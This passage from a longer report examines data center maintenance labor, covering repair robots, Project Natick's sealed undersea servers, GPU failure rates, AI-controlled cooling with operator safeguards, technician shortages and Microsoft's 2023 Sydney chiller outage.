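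Hong and colleagues expect Levels 3 and 4 to be easier once robots have reached Level 2, but I doubt it. A supervised robot can leave every odd case, such as a bent latch or a mislabeled cable, to its supervisor, but at Level 3 it would have to solve those cases itself. Self-driving cars spent many years at a similar stage.

Google's best-known hardware robots are industrial robots that smash old hard drives, so they don't need to handle fragile parts gently. Data Center Frontier's *Will Robots Usher in the Lights-Out Data Center?* reports that Google's data center chief, Joe Kava, disclosed their use in 2018. Google and Microsoft both announced further investments in data center robots in 2024, and Amazon has talked about robots that help recycle components.

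### Racks for robots

The alternative is to change the hardware so that a simpler robot can handle it. A former Meta employee told WIRED that everything in the data center had been designed so that human hands could do each repair in five minutes, and that redesigning it all would take time.

A modest version would standardize the parts robots touch. Large data centers use dozens of transceiver designs. The end that plugs into the switch follows a standard, but the end a person grasps can have almost any shape, color or stiffness. A common pull tab would let one gripper handle them all, much as the FOUP, a standard wafer carrier, lets overhead transport systems in fabs use one type of gripper.

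A more radical version removes the cables, as in the rack for robots that the Japanese telecommunications company SoftBank presented in September 2025. In racks of this type, connectors at fixed points at the back join as the server slides in. The robot only has to push or pull the server in a straight line, which is far easier than threading a plug through loose cables.

One drawback is that a broken connector at the back of the rack may be harder to repair than a cable is to swap, and several servers may have to shut down for the repair. Operators also lose some freedom to rearrange the connections. People still have to look after the fibers between racks, unless a robot does that too. DE-CIX, which runs internet exchanges, built a robot in Frankfurt that plugs and unplugs fibers with an arm mounted on the frame where they meet. It works in one fixed place, with connectors that DE-CIX knows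 in advance, so it avoids most of the difficulties that the Watney robots face.

Data centers can redesign their equipment more easily than fabs because they replace it sooner. If GPUs last only as long as AI Impacts estimates, an operator could replace most of its AI racks within a decade. A company like Meta also orders enough hardware to influence its design. Robots designed to work on existing racks may therefore be needed mainly during the transition, or in older buildings that operators don't want to refit.

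### Why AI racks are both harder and easier

Nvidia's newest racks already have some features that would help a robot replace hardware. The common 72-GPU version of the GB200 or GB300 rack holds 18 trays with four GPUs each. As a tray slides in, it connects at the back to power, cooling liquid and the copper links between the GPUs. The liquid couplings seal themselves when disconnected. In these respects a robot could handle a tray much like a server in a cableless rack, and the trays would be in the same positions across thousands of identical racks.

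The front of the tray is the difficult part because it still has fiber cables that lead to the rest of the data center. A technician has to unplug them in order, keep them clean and return each one to the right port. The rack also has far more cables than an ordinary one, which is probably why Meta considers this work beyond its robots.

A tray full of GPUs and metal cooling plates is much too heavy for the arms in Microsoft's experiments, so a robot would need a lift that lines up exactly with the slot. If a coupling leaks, liquid can drip onto the trays below. A full rack weighs more than a metric ton, which makes Meta's tuggers more useful.

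Operators can't afford a spare link for every GPU, so a single broken link may take a large part of a cluster offline. That makes fast repair more valuable, but it also gives operators a reason to keep robots away from working racks until the robots are very reliable, since a mistake could cause an outage.

### Who looks after the robots

People still supervise the Watney robots at Altoona, and a supervised robot can easily need more labor than it saves. Suppose a robot takes *k* times as long as a technician, one person watches *n* robots, and the robots hand a share *f* of their jobs back to a technician. The human labor per job, compared with a technician doing everything, is then

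k/n + f.

If a robot is three times slower than a technician and has its own supervisor, each job takes three times as much human labor, even if the robot never fails. With one supervisor for ten robots and 10% of jobs handed back, labor falls to 40% of the original level. If the robots handed back 40% of their jobs, roughly the failure rate in the fiber-cleaning test, labor would fall only to 70%. To save 80%, the Meta technician's upper figure, these robots would need one supervisor for every 30 robots and a 10% failure rate. The formula leaves out the work of charging, moving and repairing the robots.

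People also have to teach the robots. The method of He and colleagues needs about 100 demonstrations for each phase of a task, so a three-phase job takes about 300. If each demonstration lasts two minutes, a person has to spend ten hours guiding the arm. That time is easier to justify for a job that robots repeat thousands of times than for a rare repair.

Meta hasn't said who installs and repairs its robots. The suppliers probably do much of this during a trial, while Meta's staff open doors, clear cables off the floor and free robots that get stuck. Hong and colleagues don't want data center technicians to simply become robot technicians. Their modular design would help if a technician or another robot could swap out a broken unit and send it away for repair. No robot in Meta's trials is known to repair other robots.

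The remaining jobs may also change. Two employees told WIRED that Meta is developing AI software that would let it hire less skilled, lower-paid technicians and move some roles to cheaper areas such as Denver. A technician said Meta no longer wanted people who could make complex diagnoses, only people who could follow the AI's instructions without causing trouble. Meta disputes that it needs fewer skilled workers. If the employees are right, a site that loses its connection to the software or to the experts in Denver could have enough people to swap parts but be unable to find an unfamiliar fault.

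## Servers without repair in Microsoft's Project Natick

A data center needs no repair technicians or robots if its operator leaves failed servers in place. Microsoft tried this from 2018 to 2020 with Project Natick, a sealed data center on the seabed off Scotland's Orkney Islands. Its servers failed far less often than a comparison group on land. This approach is harder to apply to AI training, because thousands of GPUs have to work at the same time.

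### Two years on the seabed

The vessel was a steel cylinder about the size of a shipping container. According to Microsoft, it held 12 racks with 864 of the company's standard servers and drew a total of 240 kW from the Orkney grid. The team filled the vessel with dry nitrogen at normal atmospheric pressure, because oxygen and humidity corrode electronics. Seawater ran through radiators behind the racks and carried the heat away.

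In June 2018 a barge crew lowered the vessel 36 m to the seafloor. More than 18 groups inside Microsoft used the servers from land, while software monitored them for signs of failure. If a server broke, Microsoft took it offline and left it in its rack. The company had planned for up to five years without maintenance, but raised the vessel in July 2020 to study it.

### Six failures at sea, eight on land

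Data Center Dynamics' *Microsoft confirms Project Natick underwater data center is no more* reports the usual comparison, in which six of 855 submerged servers failed over 25 months and 8 days, compared with eight of 135 servers in a couple of racks at an ordinary data center on land. Microsoft puts the number of submerged servers at 864. The failure rates were 0.7% underwater and 5.9% on land, and Microsoft rounds the underwater rate to one-eighth of the land rate. BBC's *Microsoft's underwater data centre resurfaces after two years* reported eight underwater failures instead of six, which would make the land rate about six times as high as the underwater rate.

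Luck is an unlikely explanation for the difference, even with only 14 failures. If both groups had been equally reliable, the chance of eight or more of those failures falling on the 135 land servers would have been about 1 in 7,000. The size of the difference is much less certain, with a standard 95% interval of about 2.5 to 30 times as many failures per server on land. Both calculations treat the failures as independent, but a single warm rack or bad batch of parts could have caused several of the land failures.

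Microsoft's team suspects that the main causes were the nitrogen and the absence of people who bump components. The absence of people fits what Microsoft's robotics researchers reported about technicians disturbing working cables. Steady temperatures may also have helped. But Natick changed all these conditions at once. A sealed room on land with ordinary air would show how much of the gain comes from keeping people out.

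If nitrogen and isolation explain most of the result, an operator could get the same benefit on land. Technicians would need breathing equipment to enter a nitrogen-filled room, though, so the data center would still be hard to visit.

### Why Microsoft ended the project

Noelle Walsh, who ran Microsoft's data center division, told Data Center Dynamics in 2024, "I'm not building subsea data centers anywhere in the world." She said the experiment had worked and cited no technical failure. Microsoft still uses Natick as a research platform. In ITPro's *Microsoft scrapped its 'Project Natick' underwater data center trial*, outside experts said the idea had never been feasible for businesses.

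Scale was probably a large part of the problem. A 240 kW vessel could power about two of Nvidia's 72-GPU racks, at roughly 120 kW each. A one-gigawatt AI data center would need more than 4,000 such vessels. If the operator replaced the servers every five years, as Microsoft intended, crews would have to raise and lower over 800 vessels a year. Raising or lowering a vessel off Orkney took a full day and required unusually calm seas, so the work would take about 1,700 barge days a year. Larger vessels would require fewer trips, but each would put more servers out of reach if something went wrong.

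### Leaving broken servers in place

Engineers call Natick's approach fail-in-place. Software moves the work off a broken server, as in any large data center, but the server stays where it is until the operator replaces the whole module. Microsoft intended to keep the vessel in use for at least 20 years, raising it every five years to load new computers and then lowering it again.

The operator has to install enough spares at the start. To have *N* working servers at the end, it needs to install *N*/*s*, where *s* is the share that survives the whole period, plus a margin in case more fail than expected. At Natick's failure rate, about 1.7% of servers would fail in five years, so 1,017 would leave an average of 1,000 working. At the land group's rate, nearly 14% would fail, and the operator would need about 1,160. Fail-in-place could therefore be practical even without Natick's better reliability,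 if the extra 16% of servers cost less than five years of repairs.

Spare servers don't help when a shared part fails. A leak or a broken cable to shore could stop all 855 at once. On a smaller scale, a failed network switch can cut off a whole rack, because one switch often connects every server in it. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites figures from Alibaba, where 0.051% of these switches have a critical error or crash each month, or about 3% over five years. Alibaba connects each server to two switches, so a server is cut off only if both fail. Over five years, that would happen to about one pair in 1,000 if the failures were permanent and independent.

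### Keeping a training run going

A single fault can halt a training run because most large runs are synchronous, meaning all the GPUs exchange results after every step. Operators can shorten the interruption by reserving spare servers for the run. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a report from the Korean infrastructure company Lablup, describes a cluster with 60 servers for training and three spares.

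Restarts take up a larger share of training runs as clusters grow. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) report in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* that at Meta, with 100,000 GPUs, a failure occurs every 18 minutes and recovery takes up to 10 minutes, which leaves 44% of the time for training. Their alternative divides the GPUs into groups of several thousand, each with a complete copy of the model. If a GPU fails, only its group stops. The other groups keep training, and the stopped group copies the model's current state from them when it returns. This cuts the stall to three minutes and raises the share of time spent on training to 80%.

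All of this works without a visit if the software can tell which server is broken. In a test with about 1,500 deliberately caused faults, Meta's diagnostic tool picked the right server 97.8% of the time and narrowed the rest down to a few candidates. Servers that keep running but calculate wrongly are much harder to find. Meta traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to seven servers, and engineers needed several hours to several days to find each cause. Slow servers can also go unnoticed. Operators of Lablup's cluster found some only by comparing speeds across training sessions.

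### Nine percent a year in the Llama 3 run

How many spares a sealed training cluster needs depends on how often GPUs fail. The best-known data come from Meta's Llama 3 run of 2024, which used up to 16,384 GPUs and had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Meta attributed 148 of them to faulty GPUs and 72 to the GPUs' memory, 220 in all. That gives an annual rate:

- 16,384 × 54 ÷ 365 ≈ 2,424 GPU-years
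- 220 ÷ 2,424 ≈ 9% per GPU and year

If each GPU has a 9% chance of a fault each year, a server with eight of them has a 47% chance (0.91^8) of a fault-free year. About 62% of GPUs (0.91^5) would go five years without a fault, but only 2% of servers (0.91^40) would.

These figures don't show how many GPUs would be dead, because a GPU that stops a training run may work perfectly after a restart. The calculation also extends 54 days of data to five years, although electronics often fail more when they are new and when they wear out. It assumes that faults occur independently across GPUs, and it leaves out drives, power supplies and network cards, any of which can disable a server whose GPUs are fine.

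### Newer clusters

Meta's later data look better at first. On a recurring training job with about 32,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues counted 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day. The Llama 3 run had 3.8, with eight GPUs per server. Faulty GPU processors and GPU memory caused 205 of the 678 interruptions on the newer job, or 30%. If these servers also had eight GPUs each, the annual rate is

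0.0023 × 365 × 0.30 ÷ 8 ≈ 3% per GPU.

Processor faults used to be the leading cause, and Meta attributes the improvement to fixing particular faults and quickly isolating faulty GPUs. The 3% may be somewhat low, because another 122 interruptions came from devices on the servers' internal PCIe connections, some of which were GPUs. Counting all 122 would raise the rate to about 5%.

The estimate for 100,000 GPUs, one failure every 18 minutes, is less encouraging. That is 80 failures a day, whereas 12,500 servers failing at the smaller job's rate would have only 29. If GPUs caused the same share of failures on the larger cluster as in the smaller job, their annual fault rate would again be about 9%.

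Lablup reports on 504 of Nvidia's newer B200 GPUs, which trained a Korean language model in late 2025. The driver software identified ten GPU faults in 55 days, an annual rate of 13% per GPU. Half were in the links between the GPUs in a server, and excluding those faults lowers the rate to 7%. With only ten faults, the true overall rate could easily be anywhere between 6% and 24%.

| Data | Faults per GPU and year | Eight-GPU servers with no fault in a year | Single GPUs with no fault in five years |
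|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama 3 run, 2024 | 9% | 47% | 62% |
| Salpekar and colleagues, 32,000 GPUs | 3% | 78% | 86% |
| Lablup, 504 GPUs | 13% | 33% | 50% |

The original 9% still looks reasonable as a cautious assumption, and 3% seems achievable on a well-run cluster. Newer chips aren't necessarily more reliable. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* cites research that found memory errors about 3.2 times as frequent per GPU on Nvidia's H100 as on its predecessor, the A100.

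### How many faults are permanent

Software can carry out Nvidia's recommended first response to each of Lablup's ten GPU faults, which is to restart the program (two faults), reset the GPU (six) or reboot the server (two). But a reset doesn't always fix the underlying problem. *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on keeping AI models available despite hardware failures, reports that IBM saw hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month, with many cases requiring repair by the vendor. If IBM meant the share of servers, 22–46% would fail at least once a year, which roughly matches what Meta's GPU failure rates imply for eight-GPU servers.

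Faults also tend to be concentrated in a few servers. In Lablup's data, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the cases where operators left a server out of a job. Operators sometimes did this only as a precaution or because the server was slow. *AIReSim* (2026), which presents a simulator for working out how many spares a cluster needs, cites studies that found systematic failures to be orders of magnitude more common than random ones. This concentration mostly helps fail-in-place, since an operator can retire the few bad servers early and keep the rest. It also means the 47% figure for a fault-free year is probably too low.

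Clustered failures are more dangerous when all the servers share a defect. A firmware bug on Meta's newer job switched solid-state drives to read-only mode. Engineers can often fix firmware remotely, but they can't fix a weak solder joint that way, and if hundreds of servers in a sealed module had the same weak joint, the spares would have it too.

The share of GPU faults that are permanent is important but hard to determine. If a third are permanent, 1–3% of GPUs would fail for good each year. After five years, 86–95% of the GPUs would still work, but only 30–67% of the eight-GPU servers would have all eight working. Training software often splits a model across all the GPUs in a server, as Lablup's cluster did, and a server with seven may be useless for that job. It could still run smaller models for users, so fail-in-place is much easier for an operator that can move aging servers to other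 work.

Another solution is to run a training job on only 64 GPUs in each of Nvidia's 72-GPU racks, so that eight per rack can fail without stopping the job. If 1% of GPUs fail permanently each year, about 99% of the racks would still have at least 64 working GPUs after five years, but at 3% only about 30% would. An operator would want a fairly precise estimate of that rate before sealing a training cluster for that long.

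### China's undersea data centers

Chinese companies have taken underwater data centers further than Microsoft did, though mainly to save electricity, water and land. Data Center Dynamics' *Building underwater* reports that Beijing Highlander launched a four-rack test vessel in a Guangdong port in 2021 and ran live data from China Telecom on it. In November 2023 crews lowered containers into the sea off Hainan for what Scientific American calls China's first commercial underwater data center. Each of its cabins lies 35 m down and holds up to 500 servers in 24 racks, according to MERICS's *China commercializing energy efficient underwater data centers*. The data center was still operating in October 2025, according to The Sun Malaysia's *China trials underwater data centres to cut energy consumption*.

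The Hainan cabins are the closest successors to Natick, because maintenance may require lifting a whole module to the surface. Their failure rates would be a valuable check on Microsoft's small experiment, but the operator doesn't seem to have published them.

A newer site at Lingang, about 10 km off Shanghai, began full operation in May 2026 and gets most of its power from offshore wind. Canakci (2026), in *World's 1st wind-powered underwater data center in China*, gives its capacity as 24 MW, but ECNS's *Waves with world's first wind power undersea data center* (2026) calls this the planned capacity. New Atlas' *World's first underwater data center powered by wind is now online*, citing Chinese state media, reports that the site was running at 2.3 MW. If all 192 racks were in use, each drew about 12 kW, less than the 20 kW per rack in Natick and about a tenth of what Nvidia's 72-GPU racks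 need. The site's ability to cool dense AI hardware at full load has not yet been shown.

Lingang also does little to test operation without repair, since its designers apparently expected the servers to need maintenance. The Star's *China trials 'energy-saving' underwater data centres* (2025) describes a design with an elevator connecting the servers to a section above the water, so that maintenance crews can reach them.

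### Computing in orbit

Satellites are even harder to visit, but the computers that have operated in orbit are small. In May 2025 China launched the first 12 satellites of a constellation meant to run AI models in space, largely to process data that satellites collect. The American startup Starcloud launched a satellite with a single Nvidia H100 in November 2025, and later said it had trained a small language model on board. These tests show that such chips can work in orbit, but one GPU is too small a sample to estimate annual failure rates.

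In November 2025, Google announced Project Suncatcher, a plan to link satellites carrying its own AI chips, with two prototypes due to launch in early 2027. In January 2026, SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million data center satellites.

Google has tested one hazard on the ground by putting a chip in a proton beam. The memory began to show irregularities at nearly three times the radiation dose expected over five years, and the chip had no permanent failure from the accumulated dose even at about 20 times the expected level. The radiation results are encouraging, but the test didn't cover launch vibration or years of heating and cooling in orbit.

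A satellite also can't use seawater for cooling, so it has to radiate its heat into space. An ideal radiator at 27 °C gives off about 460 watts per square meter on each side, so getting rid of Natick's 240 kW would take a two-sided panel of at least 260 square meters, before allowing for heat from the sun and the Earth. If the coolant runs in a single loop, a small piece of debris could puncture it and disable every server, so the designers would need to divide the cooling system as well as provide spare chips.

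### Replacing a module

Natick makes it plausible that ordinary servers could run for five years without a visit, and GPUs could probably do the same if the operator accepts some loss of capacity and installs enough spares. The power supply and any cooling plant outside the module would still need maintenance during that time.

People did a good deal of work at the start and end of Natick's two years. At the end, marine specialists hauled up the vessel and washed off the algae and barnacles. A truck took it to a yard in the north of Scotland, where workers unbolted the end cap and slid out the racks. With standard modules and a suitable port, machines might eventually do much of this. Replacing the hardware in satellites would be harder, so their operators would more likely let old satellites burn up in the atmosphere and launch new ones.

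An operator could also build several modules at once and keep the spares switched off in dry nitrogen until they were needed. If the spares stored well, three modules used one after another might provide 15 years of computing without new chips. After that, the operator would need new chips from a working fab.

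## Power and cooling technicians and Google's autonomous cooling control

An operator that never repairs its servers still has to maintain the equipment that powers and cools them. Software runs this equipment from minute to minute, and in 2018 Google let an AI system control the cooling at several data centers. Technicians still isolate, test, clean and repair the equipment.

### From the grid connection to the chip

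Transformers lower the voltage of the grid supply, then switchgear (rows of metal cabinets with circuit breakers inside) divides the power among the buildings. The power then goes through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS). If the grid fails, the UPS batteries keep the servers running for a few minutes until diesel or gas generators take over.

In a liquid-cooled rack, coolant absorbs heat as it flows through cold plates, metal blocks that sit on the chips. A coolant distribution unit pumps the liquid around a closed loop and transfers its heat to a separate water loop. That water goes to dry coolers, which work like large car radiators, or to chillers, refrigeration machines that can cool it below the outdoor temperature. Johnson Controls (2026), an American manufacturer, combines all of these in its reference design for a 1 GW AI data center, along with air handlers for the equipment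 that liquid doesn't cool.

### What controllers do unaided

If the grid fails, the UPS immediately supplies the servers from its batteries. A controller waits a few seconds in case the power comes back, then starts the generators. Once they are up to speed, transfer switches connect them to the load, and the pumps and chillers restart in stages so that they don't overload the generators. After the grid has been stable for several minutes, the controller switches the load back to the grid and shuts the generators down.

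Cooling controllers start an extra pump when the flow is too low, alternate between pumps so that they wear evenly, and start a standby if one fails. A person would often react too slowly. If the pump for a 120 kW rack stopped with 100 liters of coolant in the loop, the coolant would warm by 10 °C in about 35 seconds.

Spare equipment gives technicians more time to make repairs. In *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026), Uptime, which certifies data centers, found that 44% of operators usually have twice the power equipment they need and another 40% have one spare unit. But spares only help for long if somebody repairs the broken units. Suppose a site has five chillers and needs four, and each has a 10% chance of breaking down in a year. Without repairs, the chance that fewer than four still work is 8% after one year and 41% after three.

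### Google's move from advice to control

In 2016 DeepMind, Google's AI research company, announced that its AI had cut Google's data center cooling bill by 40%. At that time the system only made recommendations, and data center managers decided whether to follow each one, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018). The operators learned some useful practices from it, such as spreading the cooling load across more machines, but found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort. They asked whether Google could get similar savings without the manual work.

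*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes Google's autonomous cooling system. Every five minutes, the system collects readings from thousands of sensors, and neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature. The system picks the combination with the lowest predicted energy use that meets its safety limits and sends it to the data center, where a local controller carries it out.

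Google built eight safety mechanisms into its autonomous cooling control. The system rejects any action whose outcome it can't predict with confidence. It checks the remaining actions against limits set by the operators, and the local controller checks them again against its own limits. If the AI still breaks a limit, the plant automatically moves to a neutral state. Operators can also switch the AI off at any time, and the older rule-based controls take over without a sudden change in the settings.

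The savings grew from 12% at launch to about 30% after nine months. Google kept the AI within a narrow operating range, which may partly explain why the savings were lower than the 40% claimed in 2016. Both figures are uncertain. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that the 40% claim drew criticism for its lack of peer review and reproducibility. For the 30% figure, Google compared the AI with the sites' past performance, so equipment upgrades could account for some of the improvement.

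The percentages also refer only to cooling. The average data center in Uptime's survey uses 52 kWh for cooling and other overhead for every 100 kWh of computing. If cooling took 40 of those 52, a 30% cut would save 12 kWh, or 8% of the site's electricity. Google's data centers were already more efficient than most, so the saving there was probably smaller. Google hasn't said how many hours of operators' work the system saved.

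### The trial in two commercial buildings

A later experiment offers better evidence. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, tested a similar system on the chillers of a university campus and of a building with shops, apartments and a clinic. The AI and the existing rule-based controller alternated daily for three months. The researchers ignored the first two hours after each switch and compared only hours with similar weather and cooling demand. The AI used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. The supplier had tuned the existing controllers beforehand, so the AI might save more at an ordinary plant.

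Every five minutes, the AI sampled about 100,000 combinations of 12 settings. For each one, a group of neural networks predicted the energy use and 24 other quantities, such as water temperatures. The spread between the networks' answers served as a measure of uncertainty. The AI kept a combination only if

μ + α·σ ≤ u,

where μ is the average prediction for a quantity, σ is the spread, α sets the degree of caution and u is the limit. Suppose the water must stay below 8 °C and α is 1. A combination with a prediction of 7.5 °C and a spread of 0.3 °C passes. Another with 7.2 °C and a spread of 1 °C fails, even though its average is lower. From those that passed, the AI usually chose the one with the lowest energy use, with a similar penalty for uncertainty. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), it returned control to the old rules if no action was safe.

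People did a lot of work to make this possible. Facility managers could easily tell whether a particular situation was acceptable, but had never had to write down all their limits. The AI needed 59 limits on its settings, as well as limits on the 24 predicted quantities, and in some cases no action satisfied them all.

The savings were smaller in hot weather and at high load, when the cooling equipment ran near full capacity and the AI had fewer choices. A data center full of busy GPUs may therefore save less on a hot day. Scale, bacteria and dirt also build up in a chiller's heat exchanger and lower its efficiency over months or years. In the trial, the AI could adapt to this buildup, but efficiency recovered only when someone cleaned the heat exchanger.

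### Deployments in 2025 and 2026

Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, ran a similar test in a large working data center. Their system learned from past operating data and then controlled the air-cooling units for a total of 2,000 hours, or about 83 days. It saved 14–21% of the cooling energy without breaking a safety limit, but the test may not have included any rare faults. Meta has used reinforcement learning to adjust airflow since 2021. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) reports 20% less fan energy and 4% less water at one pilot region.

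AI training makes cooling harder to control because thousands of GPUs can go from idle to full power within seconds. According to Phaidra (2026), an ordinary controller reacts only once the coolant has warmed up, which takes three to five minutes. The company is led by Jim Gao, who cowrote Google's 2018 announcement. Its software monitors the racks' power draw instead and adjusts the coolant distribution unit in under 10 seconds. In tests at working sites, it reduced temperature overshoots by 75–80%. These are Phaidra's own figures, but the cloud company CoreWeave is extending the software to all its liquid-cooled data centers, which suggests that it works well enough to be worth buying.

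Most operators are more cautious. According to Zhan and colleagues, most data centers still use controllers that engineers tune by hand and set conservatively to avoid overheating. In Uptime's 2026 survey, 71% of operators would trust a well-trained AI to analyze sensor data or rank alarms. Only 31% would let it adjust settings such as cooling temperatures within fixed limits, down from 35% in 2025, and 16% would let it reconfigure electrical and mechanical equipment.

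Even suppliers of autonomous control sell products that support people. Aligned Data Centers is deploying a Phaidra assistant that advises its operators, much as Google's system did in 2016. *Salute & Phaidra unite to boost AI data centre cooling* (Salmon, 2026) reports that Phaidra has also partnered with Salute to sell its control software with an operations service for liquid cooling.

### The work that remains manual

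Maintenance schedules differ between sites, but most of these jobs are common:

| Equipment | Work by hand | Problem it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | Withdraw, clean and grease them; inject a test current | A breaker that sticks after years without moving |
| Generators | Change oil and filters, test fuel, run under load | An engine that won't start or stalls |
| UPS batteries | Check connections, replace aging units | One weak battery that disables a whole string |
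| Air handlers and dry coolers | Change filters, wash coils | Poor airflow and overheating |
| Pumps and chillers | Replace seals and bearings, clean tubes | Leaks and lost capacity |
| Coolant loop | Take samples, add chemicals, change filters | Corrosion, bacteria and blocked cold plates |

Backup equipment needs regular tests because it is idle most of the time and a fault can go unnoticed until the grid fails. In a separate Uptime survey this year, respondents linked 39% of power-related service outages to UPS failures, 34% to transfer switches and 28% to generators.

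Managing coolant chemistry is a newer task for many technicians. The channels in a cold plate can be narrower than a tenth of a millimeter, so a little rust or bacterial slime can block them. Sensors can measure acidity and conductivity continuously, but a technician usually has to send a sample to a laboratory to identify the bacteria or metals in it. Topping up with the wrong fluid can also damage the cooling loop.

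Software can contain a coolant leak, but a technician has to repair it. Nvidia puts leak sensors inside the server trays of its GB200 and GB300 systems, along the pipes and racks, and elsewhere in the data center. Nvidia (2026) describes software that can respond to a leak by stopping the affected jobs, isolating the servers, cutting power and closing valves. The operator sets in advance how much to shut down, based on where the leak is and how many devices it affects. The Open Compute Project's *Cold Plate Leak Detection and Intervention* covers both manual and automatic shutoff valves. To repair the leak, the technician has to find the bad joint, dry the equipment, replace the seal, refill the loop and remove trapped air.

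### Isolating high-voltage equipment

Before technicians can work on high-voltage switchgear, they have to make sure that it's dead and will stay dead. The procedure usually has four steps:

1. Move the load to another supply and open the breaker.
2. Pull the breaker out of its contacts to leave a gap, then fit a padlock and a warning tag.
3. Test the conductors for voltage. The technician tries the tester on a live source before and after, in case the tester itself is broken.
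4. Connect the conductors to earth, so that any unexpected current flows safely into the ground.

An operator can do the first step from a control room, but the rest normally requires a person at the equipment. A screen may show a breaker as open even though one contact has welded shut. A data center also has several power sources, so a generator, UPS or second grid connection could make a cable live after the technician has disconnected the first source. The padlock protects the technician from colleagues and software, because nobody can restore the power while the technician has the key. American safety rules require a qualified person to test the circuit before anyone treats it as dead.

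Technicians can already use motorized tools to pull out the breaker from a distance, in case it causes an explosive electric arc. A robot that did the whole job wouldn't need protection from electric shock, but it would still have to test for voltage before earthing a conductor, since earthing a live one could destroy the switchgear.

People also make mistakes when working on the equipment. Uptime Institute's outage findings, which appear alongside *Uptime's 15th Annual Global Data Center Survey Results* (2025), show that nearly 40% of organizations had a major outage caused by human error within three years. In 85% of these cases, staff had not followed procedures or the procedures were flawed. That gives operators a reason to automate routine switching and to have a second person check each step of a rare job.

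### Patrol robots

Robots have taken over some inspection rounds. *Robot dogs priced at $300,000 a piece* (Angelo, 2026) reports growing interest from data centers in Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics. Spot can patrol the perimeter, inspect equipment and help staff notice puddles or leaks. It costs $175,000 to $300,000, and Boston Dynamics estimates that it pays for itself within two years.

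That seems possible if Spot replaces a guard. At $20 an hour, keeping one guard on patrol around the clock costs about $175,000 a year. The saving is less clear for technicians, because an inspection round may take only an hour or two per shift, and Spot, like UMC's inspection robots, leaves the repairs to them. Fixed sensors may also be cheaper where leaks are likely, so patrol robots are probably most useful across large areas with few sensors.

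### How many technicians a site needs

John Booth of the consultancy Carbon3IT told Data Center Dynamics that a night shift usually has three people, with perhaps more during the day. Ron Davis of Uptime told the publication that sites differ too much for a reliable rule of thumb. Operators have to work out how many people must be present for checks and emergencies, then add the hours needed for planned and unplanned maintenance.

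Keeping one position filled around the clock takes 8,760 hours of work a year. If each employee works 1,750 hours after holidays, sick leave and training, that requires five people, so a team of three on every shift requires 15. If a hypothetical site also needs 17,500 hours of maintenance a year beyond what the shift teams do, it needs ten more employees or contractors. A site twice as large would need roughly twice the maintenance, but perhaps the same night shift. The number of staff per megawatt can therefore be misleading without the size of the site.

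Emergencies can determine the minimum number of staff a data center needs. After technicians had to restart chillers by hand during a 2023 outage in Sydney, Microsoft temporarily increased its night team from three to seven. The three were only the people available to reset chillers, and other staff were also on site. Microsoft later said that three would have been enough with a better restart sequence. Under the earlier assumptions, adding four people to every shift would require 20 more employees, so fixing the software that should have restarted the chillers could save far more labor than a robot that changes filters.

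### Shortages of technicians and electricians

In Uptime's 2026 survey, 53% of operators had trouble finding qualified candidates, up from 46% a year earlier. Electrical skills were among the scarcest, with 38% of operators reporting a gap, up from 25% in 2023. Junior and mid-level operations staff were equally scarce.

Keeping staff is also difficult. Uptime Institute's *2025 Data Center Staffing and Recruitment Survey* found that 57% of operators named junior and mid-level operations staff among the jobs with the highest turnover. Weinschenk (2025), in *Survey highlights industry staffing crisis*, reports that companies with their own data centers were more than five times as likely as those that rent out space to have lost someone with over ten years' service. Many of these people were probably retiring. They may know things about an old site that aren't in any manual, and had they stayed,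 they would have trained the newcomers.

Uptime sells training and staffing assessments, so it has an interest in drawing attention to shortages. Employers may also struggle to hire because they pay too little. But 55% of operators said their salary spending had risen over the past year, which is consistent with a real shortage, although some may have hired more people.

Construction accounts for part of the demand. Electricians install the switchgear and cables, while other crews weld the pipes. At a new liquid-cooled site, teams pressure-test every pipe, inspect every joint and flush the loops before they begin electrical tests, according to Vertiv's *Can liquid cooling and power mix safely in the same rack*. These crews then move on to the next project, but the site needs operating staff with many of the same skills for as long as it runs. If construction slowed, operators would probably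 find electricians more easily, but their existing sites would need just as much maintenance.

Training can't close the gap quickly. An American electrician's apprenticeship usually takes four or five years, so apprentices who start in late 2026 won't finish until about 2030 or 2031. They will then still have to learn the site where they work and its high-voltage procedures.

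## Data center outages that needed people on site

Much of a technician's work can wait for hours or days, but when a data center loses its cooling, staff have an hour or two before servers start to shut down. Incident reports may use "manual" for work done on site, such as turning a switch on a roof, or for typing a command from another country.

### Microsoft's chillers in Sydney

On the evening of August 30, 2023, lightning struck electrical equipment 18 miles from a Microsoft data center in Sydney, and the grid voltage dipped. Two of the data halls shared seven chillers, five running and two on standby. The dip stopped all five running chillers, and only one of the standby units worked, according to iTnews' *Microsoft had three staff at Australian data centre campus*, which draws on Microsoft's preliminary review.

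The automatic restart in Sydney failed because the pumps never received the signal to start. A chiller needs water flowing through it before it can run safely, so it normally signals its pump to start first. When Microsoft published the preliminary review, it was still working with the chillers' manufacturer to find out why the signal was missing.

Across the campus, 13 chillers needed a manual restart. Data Center Dynamics' *Staffing levels* quotes Microsoft's final review, which says the night team went from building to building, restarting the chillers on the roofs. The last five they reached cooled the two halls. By then the water in the loop was so hot that a mechanism that protects the chillers from damage blocked the restart. The timeline in Brent Ozar Unlimited's *Production DBA* (2023) shows that the team tried several times to restart them.

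The servers kept heating the water, and the chillers couldn't start until it cooled. Some hardware had already shut down by itself. Almost three hours after the dip, the staff shut down the rest in both halls. They were on site but did this remotely, through software. The water cooled, and the chillers were running again 38 minutes later.

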